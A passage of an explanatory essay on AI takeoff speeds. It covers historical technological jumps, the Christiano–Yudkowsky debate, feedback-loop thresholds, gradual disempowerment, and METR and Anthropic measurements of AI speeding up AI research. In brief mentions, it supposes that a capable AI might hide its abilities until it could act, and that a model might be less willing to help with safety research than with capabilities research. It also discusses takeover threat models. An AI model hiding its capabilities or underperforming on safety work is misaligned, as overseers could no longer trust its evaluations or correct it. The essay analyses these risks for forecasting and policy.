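How far ahead of trend a jump appears also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which Grace used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, but apparently nobody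 built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

The weakest part of the study is its sample, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The 32 percent is therefore at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at a broader sample of 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12 of them, or 24 percent. He assumed that only a third of those would count as large and robust on closer inspection, which lowers the figure to 8 percent.

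Even that is too high for a takeoff forecast, which concerns a jump at one particular stage of a technology's development. Grace found an average of about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or roughly 1 percent per decade. The average includes long periods of ancient history with little data, so it may understate today's rate. Still, if AI resembled other technologies, a large jump just as it reached human level would be unusual. Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years, but two trends are too few to show much.

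Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. But no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required until 1919, when planes were about four times as fast as liners. Speed and range had both improved gradually, and the transatlantic record leapt once planes could fly far enough. Grace argues that people who watched the underlying trends could have predicted a similar leap when rockets became able to cross oceans.

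AI could follow the same pattern. Suppose a system cannot run a research project until it can work for a month without a serious mistake. Its reliability could improve steadily for years with little effect on research, and then one more ordinary improvement could let it run the project.

Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new superconductor set a record in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect more fast progress, and people could not count on a quiet period to adjust.

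### Christiano's case for continuity

Paul Christiano made an influential case for smooth progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that when many groups compete to build something valuable, and a slightly worse version is easier to build and nearly as useful, someone will usually build the worse version first. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could only transform it. On this view, extremely powerful AI arrives in a world that weaker AI has already changed, and its owner has rivals close behind.

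Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. He expects the same pattern at other timescales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one and so on. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked this pattern against estimates of world output since prehistory and found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC. The industrial revolution fits the pattern. One of the exceptions coincides with the beginning of agriculture, one of the largest economic changes in history, though the early records are so sparse that the exceptions may not be real.

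Passing the test would not make a takeoff comfortable. In an example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI can replace human workers completely and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that doubling begins, AI produces only about 1 percent as much as people. If human output stays constant, the economy then grows by about 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 percent in successive years. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy doubles over the first four of those years, so Christiano would call this takeoff slow. Yet most of that four-year growth comes in the fourth year. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* calls trends of this general kind "continuous, but fast".

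According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Yudkowsky's case for jumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in 2021, in a chat that continued as a debate with Christiano. He accepts that powerful AI will have precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have close to 95 percent of the effect.

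Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten explains that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, yet only the second increase led to mathematics and spacecraft. Yudkowsky infers that a modest change to a brain or an AI can enable it to learn almost anything.

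Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to develop technology, so large improvements in that ability could remain unused for millions of years. AI companies have a strong incentive to look for such improvements, and would probably find them early, while the resulting systems were still weak. Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not select humans to be engineers either. It selected them for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. Christiano's answer explains why the human case might be a poor guide to the timing of AI progress, but it does not show that useful, moderately general AI must come years before the fully general kind.

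Yudkowsky also argues that many inventions do very little until the last piece is in place. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions. Christiano thinks such large gaps between successive versions appear where few people are looking. He expected AI companies to spend so much before a takeoff that they would fill most of these gaps.

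The historical evidence gives Christiano some support. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in other measures. This may be because jumps are more common where improvement is not the main goal, though she had not tested this directly. Nuclear weapons fit his view less well, because the jump came from a huge, deliberate investment. But that investment was itself sudden, since scientists had only recently discovered nuclear fission.

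Another argument for a jump is that software is easy to copy, so the owner of the first human-level AI could soon run a vast number of copies. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, replies that the same is true of any program, and that a new program normally replaces one that is only slightly worse and already runs on the same machines. Copying can therefore make a jump larger, but it does not create one. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a jump near human-level AI convincing, though it considered the question open.

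The two men also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky does not deny this, but says that "before" might mean a month or an hour. In 2021 Christiano predicted a stage at which AI would make the whole field's research twice as productive, perhaps followed by another doubling six months later. METR's estimate of a roughly doubled pace at Anthropic suggests that one company has reached something like that stage. This favours Christiano's account of the early part of the loop, in which weaker systems speed up research gradually, but the jump Yudkowsky expects could still come later.

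Economic growth may not settle the dispute in time either. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep most AI out of the physical economy, and a sufficiently capable AI might hide its abilities until it could act. Growth would then look normal until shortly before a catastrophe.

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a narrower disagreement, over whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky above 16 percent (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Experimental systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold standard in 2025, and Christiano conceded.

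Christiano had written beforehand that such a result might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He had also warned that it would be little evidence about continuity in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. The outcome of the bet is therefore only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

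### Jumps, thresholds and irreversible decisions

A pivotal point in AI development may mean a jump in capability, a feedback loop that becomes strong enough to sustain itself, or an irreversible decision. The last two can happen even if capability improves smoothly.

A jump is pivotal because it creates a lead. AI Impacts suggests that some scenarios, such as one group gaining a decisive advantage or a single deployment deciding the outcome, arguably require a large jump. If Christiano is right about competition, a plan that depends on one group being far ahead is unlikely to work.

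A feedback loop can cross its threshold without any jump. If each member of a population leaves 0.98 offspring on average, then after 100 generations the population is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, of its original size. With 1.02 offspring, it is 1.02^100, or about seven times its original size. A difference of 0.04 offspring determines whether the population dies out or grows until something stops it, even though its size never changes by more than 2 percent in one generation. The condition r > 1 in models of takeoff is a threshold of this kind.

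Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reactor to make the same point. If each neutron leads to 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction dies away, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows. After 100 generations the difference is still modest: the number of neutrons is 0.90 times the original in the first case and 1.11 times in the second. After 10,000 generations it has shrunk about 22,000-fold in the first case and grown about 22,000-fold in the second.

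Neutrons can go through 10,000 generations in minutes or less. If an AI generation took three months, the same number would take 2,500 years, and with a multiplication factor of 1.02, even a doubling would take almost nine years. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold is therefore not an emergency by itself, but it becomes one if the factor keeps rising or the generations get much shorter. People might not notice the crossing, since progress just above the threshold looks almost the same as progress just below it.

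Astral Codex Ten questions the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction because AI has no equivalent of neutron loss, so any system that can keep improving itself is in some sense above the threshold. But diminishing returns can have a similar effect, since they can slow progress even though no past improvement is lost.

People can also make irreversible decisions when AI progress is slow. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies, even if the model is only slightly better than last month's. A government could give AI control of a system, and its staff could then forget how to run it. In these cases AI capabilities improve smoothly, but the options open to people change sharply.

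### Critical junctures

Political scientists who study the history of states and institutions call such moments critical junctures. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines them as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The period only has to be short relative to its effects, so a juncture could last several years if its consequences last for generations. A juncture must also be critical for something specific. For example, a treaty negotiation might be a juncture for the control of AI chips but have no effect on who owns the companies that use them.

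On this definition, a juncture can pass without any change. If governments came close to agreeing a limit on AI and then failed, the negotiations would still count as a juncture, provided that agreement had been a real possibility. Historians who look only for dramatic changes will miss these cases, which makes it hard to say how often apparent turning points produce no change. The study of technological jumps has a similar sampling problem.

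Choices can also lose their influence gradually. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue one. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a level determined by chance. If the first ball is red, the probability that red ends up in the majority rises from 50 to 75 percent. A red ball drawn when the urn already holds 50 of each colour raises it only from 50 to 54 percent. Early draws therefore matter far more than late ones, although no single draw settles the outcome. Early technical standards and laws for AI could matter more than later ones for the same reason, if companies and agencies build on whatever came first.

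### Whether this is the most influential time

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that people now live during the "hinge of history", a period when their choices may determine the whole future. William MacAskill, another philosopher, doubts the strongest version of that claim in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). He asks whether people today can do more good with a given amount of resources than people at any other time. If they cannot, it may be better to save money and build knowledge for a more influential generation.

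MacAskill argues that if civilisation could last for a very long time, the initial probability that any particular century is the most influential must be very low. With a million centuries and no reason to favour one over another, it is one in a million. We would need evidence about a million times more likely if ours were the most influential century than if it were not to bring the odds to even. He doubts that the arguments about AI and other new technologies are that strong, partly because people are good at finding reasons why their own time is special. He also expects later generations to know more about how to use their influence.

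In response to an earlier version of the argument, Toby Ord objected to spreading the probability evenly. Early generations can cause extinction or make other permanent choices, and so deprive later ones of any influence. If each century has a 1 percent chance of an event that settles the future for good, the chance that it happens in the coming century is 1 percent, however many centuries might have followed. A long potential future is therefore not enough to make it absurd to think that the present is the most influential time, though Ord's objection does not show that it is.

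An AI takeoff can be worth influencing even if some later period will matter more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill himself later wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues for working now on the problems that very fast technological progress would bring.

### Takeoffs with no single point to act on

Two accounts of AI's effects imply that a decisive moment is unlikely, for opposite reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations, each of which has its own limits. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. In areas such as medicine,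 safety requirements slow adoption further. People can find and correct problems at every step, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect control over the future to depend on the day a company trains a particular model.

Software development has moved faster than that comparison might suggest. At Anthropic, Claude went from writing very little of the company's code to writing most of it in about 15 months. But an AI company writing its own code is an unusually easy case because it has no patients and few regulators to satisfy, so the example is weak evidence that hospitals or courts will change as quickly. It counts more against the view that slow adoption will also hold back AI research, because the feedback loop runs through that research.

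Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expect many small steps, but think these steps could together permanently remove people's control over their societies. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to consider what people want. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less accountable to them.

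This outcome can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. A company that keeps expensive human staff may lose business to one that does not, and a government that refuses to use AI may fear falling behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce one another. Owners of automated companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and those laws can encourage more automation.

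People may still resist. Retired people have political influence without working, so people who lose their economic role need not lose their vote or its power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such protections depend on institutions that would also be automating. If they are right, there could be a point of no return that nobody could identify, even afterwards.

### When each view favours action

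If Yudkowsky is right about jumps, safety methods must be ready before the jump, because there will be little warning and no chance to learn from slightly weaker systems. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the first group to succeed would have unusual control over what happened next. If Christiano is right, people can test their methods on those weaker systems and win over governments as the effects become visible, but they will have to deal with many competing companies and states. They would have longer to act, though judging by the example of tripling output, the most convincing evidence might arrive only in the last year or two.

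A feedback loop is easiest to contain near the threshold, where its multiplication factor is 1. Reducing a factor of 1.02 to 1 takes a cut of about 2 percent, while reducing a factor of 1.5 to 1 takes a cut of a third. People probably won't notice when the loop crosses the threshold, so acting in time requires measuring it regularly before it becomes strong. An irreversible decision is easier to anticipate, and governments can respond to it more narrowly, by delaying the release or the transfer of authority without slowing the rest of AI development.

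Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly act as AI is adopted, by making institutions more resilient and correcting harms as they appear. They oppose drastic early restrictions, which could concentrate AI in a few hands and leave society more fragile. Gradual disempowerment calls for earlier action, even though it may never produce an alarming event. Governments would have to track how much income, work and decision-making still depend on people, and respond to a steady decline while voters and workers still have enough power to insist that they do.

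## Measurements and experiments on AI speeding up AI research

AI could help researchers a great deal without making AI improve much faster, if some other limit held back progress. A useful measurement therefore has to track what AI systems can do, how much more research gets done as a result, and how much sooner that research produces better systems. Outsiders can see what current systems can do fairly well, but they can hardly see how quickly better ones are appearing, which determines how fast a takeoff would be.

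### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is a widely cited measure of what AI systems can do. METR judges a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra considers this the most useful way to make test results intuitive (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve to each system's success rate at different task lengths. A system's time horizon is the length at which its curve crosses 50 percent.

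Suppose a system completes 80 percent of tasks that take people an hour, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours, the length of the tasks it completes half the time. That length is how long the tasks take people, and the system may finish them in minutes. Since it fails half of the four-hour tasks, users can't rely on it for them. If they need it to succeed 80 percent of the time, its horizon is only one hour.

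METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew slightly more than threefold per year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised figures for 2026, puts growth at about tenfold per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from about threefold per year before 2024. Other estimates, such as the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used, are a little slower, partly because they start the period of faster growth at a different date.

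Faster growth in capabilities does not by itself show that AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, including the time horizon. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. People could have invented that method without help from AI. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

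The measure has also become much less precise. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR had very few long tasks, had often guessed how long people would need to do them, and was running out of tasks that the best systems could not do.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth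 may reflect systems passing through this easier range, but that cannot explain the rise from about five hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks, for which METR had to estimate how long humans would take, and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

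These weaknesses matter because research involves choosing what to work on, and no automatic test can check that choice. Even in programming, automatic tests can overstate success. An earlier METR study, listed in METR's *Notes*, found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. A longer time horizon on automatically checked tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how close AI is to running a research programme.

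### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR assessed the end result of Anthropic's AI research, which is how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, but METR took no payment.

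The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times is wider because it includes uncertainty beyond the statistical error in the index.

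Accounts differ on which earlier period METR used for comparison. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both give March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the previous twelve months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the pace with that of a year ago. The 19-month period is the most specific, and two accounts report it. It is also a high baseline, because reasoning models arrived during it and had probably already raised the pace.

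The result depends heavily on which models and methods are used. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own trend the better guide. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models do not fit that pattern.

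METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have been progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so AI would be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because AI was already helping somewhat during the baseline period.

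Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said its redactions protected details that could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence was missing, and acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to trust METR on this finding too because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

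### The companies' own figures

Anthropic has committed to watching for a threshold in the pace of AI progress. As Cotra describes the policy in force since July 2026, the company crosses the threshold when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's statements moved towards that threshold during the year. In April it said the effect of AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling. In August it told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the August report was less certain, and that METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),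 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. By November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Estimates of how much more individual researchers get done are higher. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that this could multiply overall research output by about 2.8, the square root of eight. The calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and that only the amount of code changed.

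The estimated overall gain is close to 2.8 times whether or not code can replace other research work. If it cannot, researchers would spend less time coding as they got faster at it, so an eightfold rise in code would require an enormous speed-up in coding, which would free most of their day for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all day coding, and a fourfold or fivefold speed-up would be enough to produce the same rise.

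Line count may be a poor measure of useful code, however. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for comparable tasks when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, reduces Kwa's estimate to about two. Researchers may also write many small programs they would not have bothered with before, such as a web page for monitoring an experiment. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5, but noted that colleagues disagreed.

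Employees give even larger figures. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in their output, and Cotra cites more recent informal reports of about a twelvefold increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted the fourfold claim as meaning that AI was as useful as giving every employee four hours for each hour that passed, including in meetings, and considered that very unlikely. In a broader survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI made them a median of three times faster but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. These figures can differ because the extra tasks people finish may be worth less.

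Small surveys can mislead in either direction. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

Anthropic also tests how well a model could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and an unreleased model in the August report scored 62.8 percent. The unreleased model was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, a general capability index, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month's progress. If Anthropic can improve research skills faster than general ability, a general index may give late warning of an accelerating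 feedback loop.

OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a component that helps generate text, and that the resulting improvements made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient. The same chips could therefore run more AI workers, but a single project cannot show how fast such gains are arriving.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra writes in her post on the assessment that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have increased the researchers' effective labour by much more than that. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

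In Cotra's calculation, AI capabilities depend on training compute and on software improvements that make the same compute go further. AI researchers mainly affect the software. If each input used to supply half of annual progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply three times as much as before to double total annual progress (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software used to supply two thirds, it has to supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

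Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in a Cobb–Douglas formula, so if the compute for experiments does not change, four times as much labour only doubles progress. Two to three times as much software progress therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep the pace doubled. Cotra suggests that after several months, the gain in labour may have to be about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and wait for one another.

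The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. The table assumes that software used to account for half of all progress, and it leaves out the adjustment for discoveries getting harder to make.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Software progress needed | Labour needed if labour and experiments matter equally | Labour needed if experiments matter twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's range) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
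| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 6 times |
| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 3 times (high end of METR's range) | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

The 27-fold and 125-fold figures are hard to believe. Probably experiments matter less than the last column assumes, the pace has risen by less than METR thinks, or something besides labour has improved. For example, the company may have given researchers more computing power for experiments. The calculation also assumes that gains from software and compute add together on the AECI, which may not be true of a benchmark index.

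A tenfold gain is close to the 12-fold gain in informal reports, but those come from the kind of self-assessment that METR distrusts. It is much higher than Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa's figure is for the spring, covers only help with coding, and concerns research progress rather than progress in capabilities, which also depends on training compute. Under one formula that he cites, doubling research progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour, and tripling it, which the table requires for a doubling of overall pace, takes about 7.4 times as much. Even so, if Redwood Research was right that the gain was below fourfold in April, it would have had to rise very quickly to reach tenfold by October.

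Cotra is mainly concerned that the gain could compound, and the METR report led many forecasters to expect a takeoff sooner. But her assumptions also make the next doubling much harder. If software and compute start out contributing equally, raising the overall pace from two to four times its original level would require seven times the original rate of software progress, and about 49 times the original labour. A tenfold gain that only doubles the pace is evidence that AI is very useful, but also that the other things research needs strongly limit its pace.

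### Reasons to expect less

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, has long argued that self-improvement has diminishing returns. If designing a mind twice as capable is much more than twice as hard, each AI generation may improve on itself less than the last one did. In the standard model, this corresponds to r below 1, which existing estimates do not rule out.

The doubling at Anthropic is some evidence against the strongest version of this view, since it happened even as easy ideas ran out. But part of the doubling may come from Claude taking over most of the company's coding, and Claude's share of the code cannot rise much further. Further acceleration has to come from automating other kinds of work, or from making the automated work better or cheaper. Only a longer run of data could show whether the pace keeps rising or levels off.

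Nathan Lambert, who researches open language models, calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because AI helps to build better AI, but some of the benefit is lost in each cycle. There is plenty of evidence of such losses. AI writes longer code than necessary, produces changes that pass tests but that maintainers would reject, and makes it easy to build tools of little value. The amount of code is therefore a poor measure of progress.

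Losses do not necessarily stop an acceleration, though. If half of a tenfold increase in work were useless, researchers would still have five times as much useful work as before. The AECI also measures the resulting models, so it already reflects most of the waste. Lambert's objection is therefore stronger against forecasts based on staff surveys or the amount of code than against METR's main estimate.

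The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks need not speed up progress if the bottleneck lies elsewhere. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve, for instance, made an important calculation in the training of Gemini models 23 percent faster, but that shortened training by only 1 percent. The calculation must have taken up roughly 5 percent of training time, so even cutting its time to zero would have saved no more than that. A company can keep finding new things to speed up, but a speedup on one task is weak evidence of how much the whole process will speed up.

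Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked at science as a whole and found that academic papers posted online did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than they had before late 2022. Output per author had risen, but mostly because papers had more authors.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery, using public records up to August 2026. The results varied sharply between fields. Reports of security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from six in all of 2025 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. Reports for cURL, a tool for transferring data, rose from nine to 36 by late June. The number of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly, although records of exploitation often lag.

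Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found it hard to distinguish an improvement in results from an increase in the number of papers. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude showed to be false in three or more dimensions. METR considered this weak evidence of acceleration.

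Algorithmic efficiency, the field closest to AI research, showed the least change. METR examined seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient and found no clear acceleration in any. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI was credited with five contributions, which accounted for little of the total progress. Progress in the contest had been more regular since September 2025, possibly because some entrants used AI without saying so. METR called the overall result "somewhat of a puzzle".

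Secrecy may explain why public records have stayed flat. AI companies have little reason to publish the improvements that matter most to them, and Anthropic has limited how much its public model Fable 5 can help with building frontier language models. Priorities may also explain it, since companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws and may have spent less on improving chess programs. In either case, research inside AI companies could be speeding up without affecting public records. But the records would also be flat if AI were still poor at finding better algorithms, so the strongest evidence for acceleration is still evidence that outsiders cannot inspect.

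### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial can show how much people would have done without AI, which surveys and trends cannot. In early 2025 METR recruited open-source developers and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of their tasks. They took about 20 percent longer on average with AI. They believed it had made them about 20 percent faster, so a survey alone would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

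The trial is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026. It tested much older models, and Kwa attributes part of the developers' misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which is not a problem at Anthropic. The trial is more useful as a warning about self-reports, because writing code with AI may be more fun than writing it by hand, and people who enjoy the work may overestimate how much they achieve.

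When METR tried to measure the effect again in 2026, it could not run a proper randomised trial because developers so strongly preferred to use AI. Some selection effect was almost unavoidable, because if people refuse to do certain tasks without AI, the tasks left in the trial are likely to be those where AI helps least, and the trial will underestimate its value. The refusals suggest that developers found the tools much more useful than before, but the 2025 trial shows why their preferences are not a substitute for measuring the speed-up.

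METR has looked for ways to measure the productivity gain from AI without taking AI away from anyone. Amy Deng, for example, examined 5,305 records of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to see whether such records could put an upper limit on the gain. With this method, someone still has to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI.

### AI systems as researchers

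A more direct experiment is to give AI a research problem and compare its results with people's, as Anthropic did in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker AI model has to train a stronger one without limiting its performance. Researchers use it as a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than they are. The usual score is 0 if the stronger model ends up no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

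*Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written news summary, reports that nine Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision for five days and scored 0.97, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. If those figures are right, the agents solved almost all of the problem as the experiment defined it. But the problem suited them unusually well, because they could try an idea, get a score and try again. People had already decided that the problem was worth studying and how to measure success. The experiment shows that AI can do the search that follows those decisions, which is a large part of research, but it does not test whether AI could have made them.

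A low score in this kind of experiment could reflect a model's willingness as well as its ability. If a model were less willing to help with safety research than with capabilities research, it could speed up capabilities more, even if governments and companies hoped to use it to speed up safety research.

### Testing whether compute is the bottleneck

None of these studies measures how much progress extra AI labour could make without extra chips, which is the main dispute over whether software improvements alone could produce an intelligence explosion. The historical data cannot settle it because companies expanded their staff and computing power together. Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that would separate the two by giving groups randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improved an AI system in the same time.

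Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most compute to their best teams and most promising ideas. In a simple comparison of projects with more and less compute, some of the effect of the researchers' skill would therefore look like an effect of compute. If groups with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, researchers could evidently make up for scarce chips by choosing better or smaller experiments. If those groups found only slightly more than a tenth as many, extra labour would be of little use without more chips.

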